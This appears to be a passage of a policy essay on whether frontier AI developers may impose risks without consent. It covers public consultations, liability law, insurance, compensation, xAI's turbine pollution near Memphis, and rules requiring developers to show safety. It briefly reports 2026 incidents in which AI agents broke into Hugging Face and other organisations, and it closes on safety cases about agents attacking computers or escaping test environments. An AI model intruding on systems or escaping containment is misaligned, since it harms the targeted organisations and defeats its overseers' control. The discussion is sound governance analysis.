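In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a *Statement on Superintelligence* calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, as well as Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump.

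The statement puts the burden of persuasion where Shrader-Frechette would put it, on those who want to proceed. At present a company may continue until a government stops it, whereas the statement would keep a ban in place until scientists and the public were satisfied.

But "strong public buy-in" is vague about how many people must agree, how to measure their agreement, and whether the public means Americans or everyone on Earth. Even if 80 percent of humanity approved, about 1.6 billion people would still not have agreed. Buy-in therefore avoids the veto problem by giving up each person's right to refuse, and imposing the risk on the minority needs some further justification, such as the fair terms that Hansson asks for.

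Even requiring majority consent would demand far more consent than developers have sought so far. It would also give them a reason to earn people's trust before building the most dangerous systems. But they might instead try to win a majority through advertising, so the requirement's value would depend on the information people receive before they answer.

### Public panels and company consultations

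Citizens' assemblies try to give people the information they need to consent. Organisers choose members by lot so that they resemble the wider population, and give them time to hear experts and discuss what they have learned. In early 2024, Belgium, which then held the presidency of the Council of the European Union, brought together 60 randomly selected people for three weekends on AI. They could question specialists and make recommendations, which helps people understand the subject far better than a poll does. Their influence was small, partly because European negotiators had already settled the main terms of the AI Act in December 2023.

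AI companies have consulted more people about narrower questions. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans what rules an AI system should follow. The participants proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the result, and in 2024 it added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the rules for its commercial models.

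OpenAI published the results of a similar exercise in 2025. It asked more than 1,000 people in several countries to judge how its models should respond to various requests, and compared their answers with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. It adopted some changes based on the answers and put off or rejected others.

Both companies could have ignored the public, and the disability principle is a real improvement. But by Shrader-Frechette's standards, the exercises were not negotiations. The participants had no bargaining power, because the companies chose the questions and decided which answers to use. Nobody gave the participants independent experts and lawyers to examine the companies' safety claims. Anthropic had an outside partner, but people without a stake in the outcome controlled neither exercise. The Belgian panel came closer to meeting the conditions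 on expertise and neutrality, but it had no power over any developer.

The companies also asked how their models should behave but never whether to build more powerful ones, so taking part in these consultations didn't amount to consenting to more powerful models. When Cambridge, Massachusetts, considered whether to allow recombinant DNA research in 1976, its council sought a temporary halt to the riskier experiments while the citizen board studied them. The board then recommended letting the work proceed under extra safeguards. Its approval mattered because the council might have kept the halt in place if the board had advised against the research.

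## Whether AI developers could compensate those they put at risk

People who never consented to a risk can still have a claim to compensation. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle a lawsuit by authors who had never dealt with the company but whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Money could largely make up for the authors' loss, as it could for a company that has to rebuild its systems after an AI agent breaks in. But no developer could pay for a disaster that killed a million people, and compensation would be impossible if AI killed everyone.

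### Ordinary losses in Europe

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), on defective products, applies to products that companies first put on the market or into service after 8 December 2026. The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that the directive treats software as a product, including software that people use over the internet. An injured person has to show that the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect and that the defect caused her damage, but she doesn't have to show that the developer was careless. No contract or national law may limit the amount she can recover, so the developer is fully liable for the kinds of damage covered. Member states have to pass their own laws to put the directive into effect, and by June 2026 only Hungary had done so, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*.

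The directive also helps victims who would struggle to prove what happened inside a complicated system. A court can order the developer to hand over evidence, and must presume a defect if the developer refuses. If the technology's complexity makes it excessively difficult for a victim to prove her case, she only needs to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The developer may then try to prove otherwise. A rule like this would have greatly helped the cancer patients in Shrader-Frechette's examples.

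Yet the directive would have done little for the victims of the 2026 agent incidents, even if they had all been in Europe. Only individuals can claim under it, so Hugging Face couldn't. It covers only death, injury, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the destruction or corruption of private data. A patient whose records an agent copied without altering them could claim only if she suffered a medically recognised psychological injury, though she might have a claim under data protection law. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that the directive doesn't cover money lost through an AI agent either, and that JPMorgan leaves such losses with the customer.

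Developers also have two defences. A manufacturer isn't liable if it proves that it never put the product on the market or into service, which could cover the internal model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes a growing debate about who should be responsible for harm done during testing. A manufacturer also escapes liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although countries may remove this defence for some products. Because developers can't fully predict how their AI will behave, this second defence could leave victims to pay for many accidents. On Shrader-Frechette's principles, the developer should pay for the hazards nobody foresaw, because it chose to run the experiment and the victims didn't.

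The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022, which would have made it easier for businesses as well as individuals to prove that someone's carelessness with AI had harmed them. It withdrew the proposal in 2025, leaving these claims to national law (Micallef Grimaud, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*, 2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialists and Greens called for a new liability law in October 2026, and one Green member wanted it to cover testing and development. A leading centre-right member replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. But the Act relies on safety duties and fines, and gives the people harmed no right to damages.

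### Proving a claim in the United States

In the United States, most claims for accidental harm require proof of negligence, so the victim must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused her loss. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, objects that judges and juries might have to interpret cutting-edge research to decide what reasonable care is. He would treat advanced AI like blasting with dynamite, where the law makes the blaster pay for damage from flying debris however careful he was. OpenAI would then owe Hugging Face compensation for the intrusion even if its precautions had been excellent.

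Strict liability of this kind is becoming popular, but Kahn (2026) warns in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* that it might not work, could curtail open-source AI, and might push AI companies into their customers' lines of business. The worry about open source makes sense because a developer who gives a model away can't control what others do with it and earns nothing from them to pay for insurance.

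Strict liability also leaves the victim to prove causation. Suppose a fraudster uses a woman's health insurance number after an AI agent, a criminal gang and a careless clerk have all exposed it in the same year. She can't tell which leak he used. The court in the DES case divided liability by market share, but that method doesn't work for three unrelated leaks.

Causation is even harder to prove when an AI system does harm by influencing someone. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in 2025, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death and said his suicidal thoughts began years before he used it. Even if a court requires the company to produce every conversation, it may not be able to determine what he would have done without them.

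The Indian Express' *AI is going rogue. Who should be held responsible?* describes four legal actions from one week in autumn 2026, after the agent incidents. Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safety measures approved by an outside group. A Californian non-profit sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under the state's unfair competition law. A federal investigation into possible harm to consumers became public, and California's attorney general announced a subpoena. None is a claim for damages by an organisation that the agents broke into. The non-profit's suit couldn't lead to such damages, because that law allows private plaintiffs to obtain court orders and the return of their money but not compensation for other losses.

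Few people now argue that developers should be exempt. Nvidia's chief executive, a senior White House adviser and a former head of the Federal Trade Commission have all endorsed the idea that AI companies are liable, and Altman has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expects the Trump administration's support for liability to lead to conflicts over who pays.

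### What insurers will cover

A right to damages is worth little against a company that can't pay them. Some insurers sell cover for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 underwriters at Lloyd's of London began covering businesses whose chatbots malfunction. Other insurers are pulling back, and in January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources said the true figure was much lower. $300 million is a fifth of what Anthropic agreed to pay authors in its copyright settlement.

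Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes handling larger accidents under the same arrangements as nuclear power. The developer alone would be liable, regardless of fault, up to a cap, and would have to carry insurance. Shrader-Frechette opposes such caps. Trout answers that bankruptcy already limits what any company can pay. If the legal cap is well above what the developer could pay and the developer is insured, victims will receive more than they would from an uninsured developer with unlimited liability.

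Trout also thinks that the most successful developers are likely to be those that most underestimate the risks. Insurance premiums would make them pay now for risks they would ignore if they faced only a possible future lawsuit. Insurers would have reason to inspect developers and fund safety research. Trout's precedent is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American reactor operators police one another. It once got a utility's two top executives dismissed by sending the warnings they had ignored to the company's board and the government regulator.

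Trout thinks that a cap far above about $200 billion wouldn't make developers much more careful. At $10 million per life, roughly the figure American regulators use, $200 billion would compensate for 20,000 deaths. If a million people died, it would cover 2 percent of the loss, about the same share as the American nuclear cap once offered for an accident on the scale of Chernobyl. A higher cap might not prevent any accidents, but survivors and the families of the dead would still have a reason to want it. Trout expects governments to cover the risks that private insurers can't.

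The nuclear precedent is also more reassuring about moderate accidents than about catastrophes. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds that nuclear insurers carefully assess each reactor and seem to successfully price the risk they bear, but that policy limits protect them from catastrophic losses. An insurer whose policy pays at most $500 million loses the same amount whether an accident causes $1 billion or $1 trillion in damage, so it has little reason to study what would make an accident that much worse.

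AI is also harder to insure because people may disagree about whether it caused a loss. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) considers nuclear energy the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines, but accepts that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe can seem less clear. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) foresees disputes over what counts as an AI incident. A nuclear meltdown is easy to recognise, but if criminals use an AI model to help them shut down a power grid, the developer's insurer could refuse to pay on the grounds that the criminals caused the loss.

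### When no insurer will take the risk

Shrader-Frechette suggests that if no private insurer will take on the financial risks of a technology, perhaps taxpayers shouldn't either. Insurers lose money when they underestimate a danger and lose customers when they exaggerate it, so their refusal is useful evidence about the risk. *Nuclear Liability After Three Mile Island* compares estimates made before the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island and concludes that private insurers had judged the risk more accurately than the government. Nuclear liability arrangements were based on the assumption that insurers would overestimate it.

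But insurers can have reasons other than danger to refuse coverage. Legal Planet's *The Story of the Price-Anderson Act* (2011) lists uncertainty, correlated losses, and the chance that one huge event will wipe everything out. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1 percent chance per year of losing $1 million through faulty software. If they all use different programs, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year and will hardly ever get more than 130. If they all use the same AI model and a single flaw would hit them all, the insurer will pay nothing in most years but $10 billion about once a century. Each business faces the same risk in both cases, and the insurer's average cost is still $100 million a year, but few insurers could survive the year with the $10 billion loss.

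Insurers also charge extra when they don't know the odds. If several bid for the same customer, the one that most underestimates the danger will offer the lowest price and win, so they all have reason to add a margin. A new technology can therefore be expensive to insure, or uninsurable, without being especially dangerous.

Shrader-Frechette's test is useful for deciding who should carry an unknown risk, but it can't prove that a technology is too dangerous to use. If a developer says that insurers are refusing coverage only because they lack data, it is asking taxpayers to take on a risk that insurers can't evaluate. A government can survive a $10 billion loss better than an insurer can, which is a good reason for public insurance but not for providing it for free.

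In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Dattani (2026) proposes that frontier AI companies jointly own an insurer. With their own money at stake, they would enforce standards and review one another's incidents. This would test the developers' confidence, since a company that thinks the danger is small should be willing to help insure its competitors. But the pool would have few members, and a large enough disaster could bankrupt them all.

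### Weil's punitive damages

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, thinks that neither ordinary damages nor insurance can deter the worst accidents. He writes in Noema that if an AI system killed a million people, the damages would bankrupt the company and exceed any plausible insurance policy. The company therefore has no financial reason to care whether an accident would kill one million people or a hundred million. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he proposes collecting the money earlier, through punitive damages in cases where the harm is small enough for the company to afford them.

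As a simplified example, suppose releasing a model creates a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing a million people. That is 10 expected deaths, or $100 million at $10 million per life. Suppose the model also has a 10 percent chance of causing a small accident of a similar kind, after which a court would add $1 billion to the ordinary damages. Before the release, the expected cost of these added damages to the developer is $100 million, the same as the expected harm from the disaster. The developer then has a reason to spend up to that amount on preventing the disaster.

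American law doesn't currently allow this. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* identifies the need to prove negligence and the tight limits on punitive damages as obstacles. The limits may be harder to remove. If the small accident in the example did $5 million of damage, the punitive award would be 200 times that amount. But the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of more than nine times the ordinary damages would be constitutional. Harvard College's (2026) announcement of a talk by Weil describes a fuller plan, which includes strict liability and insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities.

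A developer could also respond to Weil's rule by preventing small accidents without reducing the risk of a catastrophe. Weil accepts in an online discussion that companies would have strong incentives to eliminate such accidents. He replies that punitive damages should depend heavily on how closely the small harm is tied to the catastrophe, so that a developer pays most where preventing one would also help to prevent the other. This improves the incentive, but a jury would have to estimate a relationship that AI researchers don't understand well. The jury would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, and if its figure were ten times too high or too low, the award would be too. No court could award damages if the first serious accident killed everybody.

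Markus Anderljung and two colleagues would give lawsuits the smaller role of filling gaps until governments regulate AI properly. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, disagrees because he thinks liability directly addresses the main problem, which is that developers impose risks on others without paying for them.

Weil's rule would make developers pay for those risks, but the money wouldn't necessarily go to the people who bear them. In the example, the $1 billion would go to whoever suffered the small accident, and the million people whose lives were in danger would get nothing. That is acceptable if the purpose is deterrence rather than compensation. Some American states already take a share of punitive damages for public funds. A similar rule for AI could spread the money more widely, though a state fund would still leave out people at risk in other countries.

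### Paying everyone in advance

If a disaster would leave nobody to receive compensation, the developer would have to pay people for the risk beforehand. Under a purely hypothetical 1 percent chance that an AI system will kill all 8 billion people on Earth, the expected toll is 80 million deaths. At $10 million per life, the developer would owe each person $100,000, for a total of $800 trillion, or about seven times what the world produces in a year.

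The total depends on a probability that nobody knows:

| Assumed chance of killing everyone | Expected deaths | Total owed | Owed to each person |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1 in 100** | 80 million | $800 trillion | $100,000 |
| **1 in 10,000** | 800,000 | $8 trillion | $1,000 |
| **1 in a million** | 8,000 | $80 billion | $10 |

No company or government could pay in advance for a risk of 1 in 100, though a group of rich companies perhaps could for a risk of 1 in a million. The calculation therefore can't establish that compensation is impossible. But developers who publicly accept that the risk could be several percent are, by their own estimate, imposing a risk far larger than they could pay for.

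The $10 million figure is also unreliable here. Economists derive it from small risks, for instance by finding that workers want about $1,000 a year more for a job with an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of death. Most people would want much more than a hundred times that amount to accept a 1 in 100 chance, and some would refuse at any price. People in poor countries accept less money for the same risk because they have less, and a developer who used their lower figures would be taking advantage of their poverty. The calculation also leaves out the loss of future generations. This suggests that $800 trillion is too low for a 1 percent risk, if the people at risk set the price.

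The example also leaves out the benefits, so it can't show that building the system would be wrong. Someone who judges by expected utility might value cures and economic growth at more than $800 trillion. But if those benefits are to justify the risk to each person, they have to reach each person.

### Lower prices, shares and dividends

Lower prices would not compensate people for the risks of AI, though a developer might argue that they would, because AI will make medicine, legal advice and many other things cheaper. The lower prices are a real gain, but they mostly benefit people who buy a lot, while a risk of extinction falls on everyone equally. A farmer who has never been online may get very little. Developers would also cut prices to attract customers even if their models endangered nobody, so the lower prices are no more a payment for risk than the taxes that Peelle's utilities would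 have owed anyway.

Public ownership could spread the gains more evenly. In his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, Altman proposed that large companies give a national fund shares worth 2.5 percent of their value each year, and that the fund pay every American adult. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil-funded investment fund since 1982, so a government can run such a scheme.

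The payments would be too small to compensate for a large risk. Suppose AI companies were together worth $5 trillion and gave the public a tenth of their shares. Divided among everyone on Earth, the shares would be worth $62.50 per person, enough to compensate for a 1 in 160,000 chance of death if a life is valued at $10 million. If only the 340 million people in the United States received them, each would get about $1,470, enough for a chance of roughly 1 in 6,800, but everyone else would face the same danger without compensation.

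Shares are also poor insurance, because they pay well if AI succeeds but may be worthless after a disaster, when victims would need the money. If an AI-driven cyberattack wiped out a family's savings, for example, its shares in the company responsible might lose their value at the same time. Cash would be better, and people would have to receive it early enough to enjoy it before any catastrophe.

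If governments held the shares, a ministry that depended on AI dividends would lose income whenever it delayed a dangerous model. Shares can carry votes, though, so a public that held enough of them could stop a project as well as profit from it. If the public held only a tenth, the other owners could always outvote it.

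## Who bears the risks of AI, and who must prove they are acceptable

The principle of prima facie political equality would require even a developer that could pay for all the harm it did to explain why some people face more danger than others. Some of the best evidence that AI exposes people to unequal risks concerns air pollution from the gas turbines that power data centres around Memphis, Tennessee.

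### Turbines around Memphis

The data centres belong to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which is now part of SpaceX and also calls itself SpaceXAI. *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*, a timeline from the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), whose lawyers represent the company's opponents, reports that local officials negotiated privately with xAI for months before the first site, Colossus 1, was announced in June 2024. Residents then noticed unpermitted gas turbines there. Sainz (2025) describes the nearby communities as predominantly Black. In April 2025 the mayor of Memphis said that only 15 of the 35 turbines were running, but aerial thermal images showed more than 30 in use. Hundreds of people attended a public meeting that month, and everyone who commented opposed a permit. The county approved a permit for 15 turbines in July.

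The same month, an xAI subsidiary called MZX Tech bought the site of a former power station in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line, to supply a second data centre, Colossus 2. According to Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*, the site is half a mile from homes and a mile from an elementary school. Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI that the turbines wouldn't need permits, because each sat on a trailer and would stay for less than twelve months. The first three turbines were on the site on 1 August 2025, and there were 18 by the end of October, according to the *Complaint* (2026) that the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, later filed in court. SELC says the first public sign that they were running came in November, when neighbours complained about the noise. The number of turbines had reached 69 by August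 2026.

In January 2026 xAI applied to build 41 permanent turbines in Southaven. Hundreds of residents attended a February hearing, and nobody spoke in favour of the plan. Mississippi approved the permit three weeks later, and its permit board upheld the decision in November after a two-day hearing, as Ireland (2026) reports in *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*. The residents could speak but had nothing to bargain with, much like the people who faced "decide, announce, defend" in the 1980s.

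Some neighbours may get money, because in August 2025 the Memphis city council voted to set aside 25 percent of the tax revenue from xAI for the communities closest to its facilities. As with the prepaid taxes that Peelle studied, the company would have owed this money anyway. The council also does not control taxes in Southaven, where the newer turbines are.

### What the satellites measured

Gas turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog and fine particles. Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*, compared satellite readings around the Southaven turbines from April to July 2026 with readings from the same dates and hours in the previous two years. Nitrogen dioxide within five kilometres had risen by about half, the most unusual increase at any of 656 US urban locations since 2020. The rise grew as more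 turbines arrived, and it followed the wind.

About 116,000 people live in the resulting hotspot, two-thirds of them in Tennessee. They are more often Black and more often poor than the people of the two surrounding counties:

| | Black residents | Residents below the poverty line |
|---|---|---|
| **Pollution hotspot** | 76% | 27% |
| **Shelby County, Tennessee** | 52% | 18% |
| **DeSoto County, Mississippi** | 33% | 10% |

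This is better evidence of unequal exposure than a count of everyone within fifty miles, like the one at Los Alamos, because it tracks the pollution itself. But the satellites measure nitrogen dioxide in the whole column of air above a place, and the nearest recently active ground monitor for the gas is 25 kilometres away, so nobody knows exactly how much of it the residents are breathing.

Researchers also disagree on how much the turbines emit. Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, estimated an average of 870 kilograms of nitrogen oxides an hour after February 2026, about 19 times what the permit for the 41 permanent turbines would allow. Qiang and colleagues instead used the list of turbines, how much they ran and each model's usual emissions to estimate 216 kilograms an hour for April to July.

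The higher figure looks hard to reconcile with the turbines' test results. Even if every turbine without modern pollution controls ran at full power all the time, they would have to emit 0.93 kilograms per megawatt-hour to reach it, but two turbines of a common model in the fleet emitted 0.36 and 0.38 in tests at another site. Either the satellite estimate is too high or the turbines are much dirtier in use than in tests. The company could settle this by publishing continuous exhaust measurements, but the state hasn't required it to make any. Even the lower figure is more than four times the rate permitted for the permanent plant.

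Qiang and colleagues use the lower figure to calculate that fine particles formed from the emissions cause about 4.4 premature deaths a year. Gauld and colleagues' higher figure would mean about 18 if deaths rise in proportion to emissions. More than 80 percent of the deaths would occur outside Mississippi, and half of them more than about 150 kilometres from the plant. The count excludes the effects of breathing nitrogen dioxide itself, such as childhood asthma, which would fall mainly on people near the plant.

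The study also found that, once sulphur dioxide and directly emitted particles are included, the turbines do about as much damage per unit of electricity as the regional grid, because the grid still burns coal. A defender of xAI could cite this result, and someone who cares only about total damage might see little difference between the two. But the turbines put more of the pollution over southern Memphis, and under the equality principle the company has to explain why those residents should bear it.

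xAI would have more trouble explaining the missing equipment. Selective catalytic reduction removes most of the nitrogen oxides from a turbine's exhaust, but in late July only 14 of the 69 turbines had such a system. The others produced 78 percent of the electricity and 98 percent of the nitrogen oxides, and fitting them with the system would prevent about 88 percent of the modelled deaths. Since xAI was already using the system on some turbines, the right comparison for judging whether the neighbours are treated fairly is the same plant with the system on every turbine.

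Whether the equipment is worth its cost depends on whose health one counts, and for how long. Over thirty years of use, a system on a new turbine prevents harm worth about 1.5 times its cost. Over one year at one site, it prevents harm worth 0.18 times its cost, and if Mississippi counted only its own residents, the figure would be under 0.3 even over thirty years. A state official could calculate this honestly and conclude that the equipment was a waste of money, because most of the people it would protect live elsewhere or would breathe the exhaust later, at the turbine's next site.

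### The company's reply

The NAACP sued xAI and MZX Tech in April 2026 over the 27 turbines then at Southaven. It asked the court to stop the turbines until they had permits and proper controls, and to impose penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. Residents have sued separately over the noise.

xAI denied wrongdoing. In its filings, as IBTimes UK's *NAACP Slams Elon Musk's xAI Data Center As A 'Potential Death Sentence'* reports, it argued that the NAACP had no standing to sue and that the turbines powered AI tools used by the American government and millions of other people. It also said it had relied on the state's view that the turbines were exempt. The US Department of Justice took its side. Bloomberg Government's *Trump DOJ Says xAI Gas Turbines Needed for National Security* (2026) describes the department's claim that the suit threatened the power supply for AI that supports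 military operations.

Outside court, the company agreed with the state in July 2026 on a timetable for removing all 69 temporary turbines. Campbell (2026), in *SpaceXAI says it will take a year to fully remove unpermitted gas turbines*, gives July 2027 as the end date and reports the company's claim that the local air meets or exceeds federal standards. The county officially meets those standards, but the NAACP says recent ozone readings there are above the limit. By the last deadline, turbines that were each supposed to stay for less than a year will have occupied the site for nearly two years. The cleanest turbines, which have catalytic systems, will go first. They may stay only until the end of 2026, while most of the others may stay until some time between March and July 2027.

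On 19 October 2026, Judge Debra Brown refused the Justice Department's request to end the NAACP's case against xAI, and she didn't consider the department's national security concerns relevant, according to Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit Against Data Center*. On 30 October she refused xAI's own request, finding that the plant was not a "mobile source" and that the state's opinion did not bind the court (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). The regulator replied that her ruling doesn't bind it either, because it isn't a party to the case, according to a statement quoted in La Nación's *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges*. At the end of November the federal government was asking for leave to appeal (Setty, 2026, *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End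 NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit*). No court has yet decided on penalties.

The reliance argument is a fair point about blame. xAI asked the regulator, got a letter saying it needed no permit, and could reasonably object to heavy fines for believing it. But a letter from Mississippi doesn't justify exposing people in Memphis to the pollution, since they had no part in writing it. The national security argument has a similar gap. If Grok, xAI's chatbot, helps defend the country, everyone in the country benefits, but Frankena's condition concerns what the people under the plume get in return for the additional pollution.

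As in Homer, Louisiana, people can make this complaint without proving a racist motive. A company has an ordinary reason to put turbines on an old power station site next to its data centre, but that reason doesn't explain why the controls are missing.

The case also shows how an exemption shifts the burden of proof. To get a permit for a plant of this size, a company must show by modelling that the emissions won't help push pollution above federal limits, and it must do so before it builds. Once the regulator called the turbines mobile, xAI didn't have to show this. Instead, its neighbours had to find out that the turbines were running, photograph them from the air and hire lawyers, and researchers had to estimate the emissions using measurements from space.

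### First jobs and cheap labour

The evidence about jobs is less clear. In August 2026 the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. But they found no widespread displacement of workers overall. In September, Wu found no spike in unemployment among graduates.

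Both findings can be true. Suppose a hundred young people would normally have started work as programmers, and now 81 do. If the other 19 take jobs in shops or go back to university, employment in programming falls by 19 percent and unemployment doesn't change. Wu's result is good evidence against a general collapse in graduate employment, but weaker evidence on whether some graduates have lost the careers they trained for. A gap between occupations also doesn't prove that AI caused it, since employers hire fewer beginners when money is tight.

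If AI did cause the gap, young workers are bearing a loss from which older colleagues and shareholders may gain. This probably doesn't violate equal protection in Shrader-Frechette's sense, because her argument starts from bodily security, and nobody has a right to a particular job. Money can also make up for lost wages, though not for a lost life. Her stricter requirements fit badly here, but it is still reasonable to ask who should pay for retraining.

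Data workers have a stronger complaint. In January 2023 *Time* magazine reported that OpenAI had hired a contractor, Sama, whose Kenyan employees read descriptions of sexual abuse, murder and torture to train a filter to recognise them. They took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour, while OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour. Some said the work had traumatised them. The workers read a great deal of this material to help protect ChatGPT's users from it.

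The workers may have preferred this job to poverty, as Amatex could have said of its asbestos workers in Mexico. But the same job with shorter shifts and proper psychological care was also possible, and the gap between $2 and $12.50 suggests that somebody could have paid for them, even after Sama's other costs.

### When everyone faces the same danger

If equal protection concerned only exposure to risk, a catastrophe that killed everyone would seem to satisfy it. The head of an AI company would die along with the farmer who has never been online, so nobody could complain of bearing more than a fair share of the risk. Shrader-Frechette's principle would then give stronger grounds for objecting to turbines in Mississippi than to human extinction.

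But her principle also covers having a say in decisions, and that say is very unequal. A few dozen executives, investors and officials can influence whether a company trains its next model, and almost nobody else can. The gains are unequal too. If the model works, its owners may become enormously rich, while the farmer gets whatever reaches her through lower prices. The owners and the farmer run the same risk for very different rewards, so they haven't received equal treatment.

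One answer is that sharing the danger makes developers careful. The owner of a pesticide plant can live upwind of it, but AI developers could not escape human extinction. This removes the suspicion that they would knowingly sacrifice others to save themselves. Unequal gains still matter, though, because someone who expects more from success can sensibly accept a higher chance of disaster.

Shared danger also doesn't prevent honest mistakes, which become more likely when several companies can each act alone. Suppose five developers independently examine a dangerous system, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all five judge it correctly is 0.9^5, or 59 percent, which leaves a 41 percent chance that at least one goes ahead and everyone bears the result. Bostrom and two colleagues called this problem the "unilateralist's curse". In practice, developers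 read the same research and would make some of the same mistakes, so the true figure would be below 41 percent but still above the 10 percent for a single developer.

A president who can launch nuclear weapons has the same power over people who never voted for him, but most people regard that as a danger to control. It is therefore a weak precedent for letting a few people decide such things. Others can at least remove a president from office, while no country's voters can remove the head of an AI company.

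The principle therefore applies even when everyone is equally exposed to a risk, but mostly for the same reason that consent matters, which is that people who bear a risk should help decide on it. It adds that when nobody can ask eight billion people, those who hold the power must justify using it, and the presumption is against them if they can't.

### What developers have to show

American drug law is a useful benchmark because it once put the burden on the regulator. Under a 1938 law, a manufacturer could start selling a new drug if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) didn't object within sixty days. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the official in charge, found the safety data inadequate and kept the application from taking effect by repeatedly asking for more. Doctors then discovered that the drug caused severe birth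 defects. If Kelsey hadn't replied in time, the company could have started selling it. Since 1962 the FDA has had to approve a new drug before anyone may sell it, so a manufacturer can no longer start selling just because the agency hasn't replied.

No rule for frontier AI works like this yet. Some are laws, some are promises, and they differ in what a developer has to show and to whom:

| | What must be shown | By whom, to whom | If it isn't shown |
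|---|---|---|---|
| **US drug approval** | The drug is effective, and safe enough given its benefits | Manufacturer, to the FDA | Nobody may sell it |
| **EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models** | The developer has assessed and reduced large-scale risks | Developer, to the European Commission's AI Office | Fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; the Commission can restrict or recall the model |
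| **Illinois SB 315** | From 2028, the developer's safety practices stand up to an audit | Developer, to an auditor | A poor audit, but no licence to lose |
| **New York's RAISE Act, from 2027** | The developer has published a safety plan, follows it and reports serious incidents | Developer, to the state and the public | Fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeated violation |
| **White House accord of 29 September 2026** | The company has internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | Six companies, to their auditors and boards | No legal penalty |
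| **Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0** | How dangerous its models are, and what it is doing about it | Anthropic, to its own leaders and the public | Anthropic decides |
| **OpenAI's Preparedness Framework** | Safeguards are sufficient for the model's level of danger | OpenAI's staff, to its own advisory group and leaders | OpenAI holds the model back |

The laws mostly require developers to have a safety plan and follow it. Developers can show this more easily than they can show that a model is safe, and a company could fully follow a poor plan. New York came closer to requiring developers to show that their models are safe. The bill its legislature passed in 2025 would have forbidden the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped the ban.

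The EU AI Act puts part of the burden of proof on the developer. It presumes that a model has dangerous capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and a developer that wants an exception has to argue for it. But the developer may put the model on the market without waiting for approval. If the Commission later wants to restrict it, officials have to find the problem while the public uses the model.

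The company policies are in some ways stricter, since they can stop a release, but each company decides whether it has met its own policy and can rewrite it. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026, Semafor reported that version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy had dropped this promise, and that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. The White House accord, which Donald Trump described as "morally binding", would add outside auditors, but the six companies have only a moral obligation to follow it.

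### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants and railways. Britain began requiring them for offshore oil platforms after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The operator has to set out what could go wrong and why its precautions are sufficient, rather than follow an inspector's checklist.

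For an AI model, the argument might start with the claim that agents in a training run won't attack anyone else's computers. The developer could support this by showing that the agents can't carry out such an attack, that they can't get out of their test environment, or that they wouldn't attack even if they could. Each of these claims needs its own evidence. If the developer relies on the test environment, for instance, it has to show that engineers have tried to break out of it and failed, and that somebody will notice if an agent gets out.

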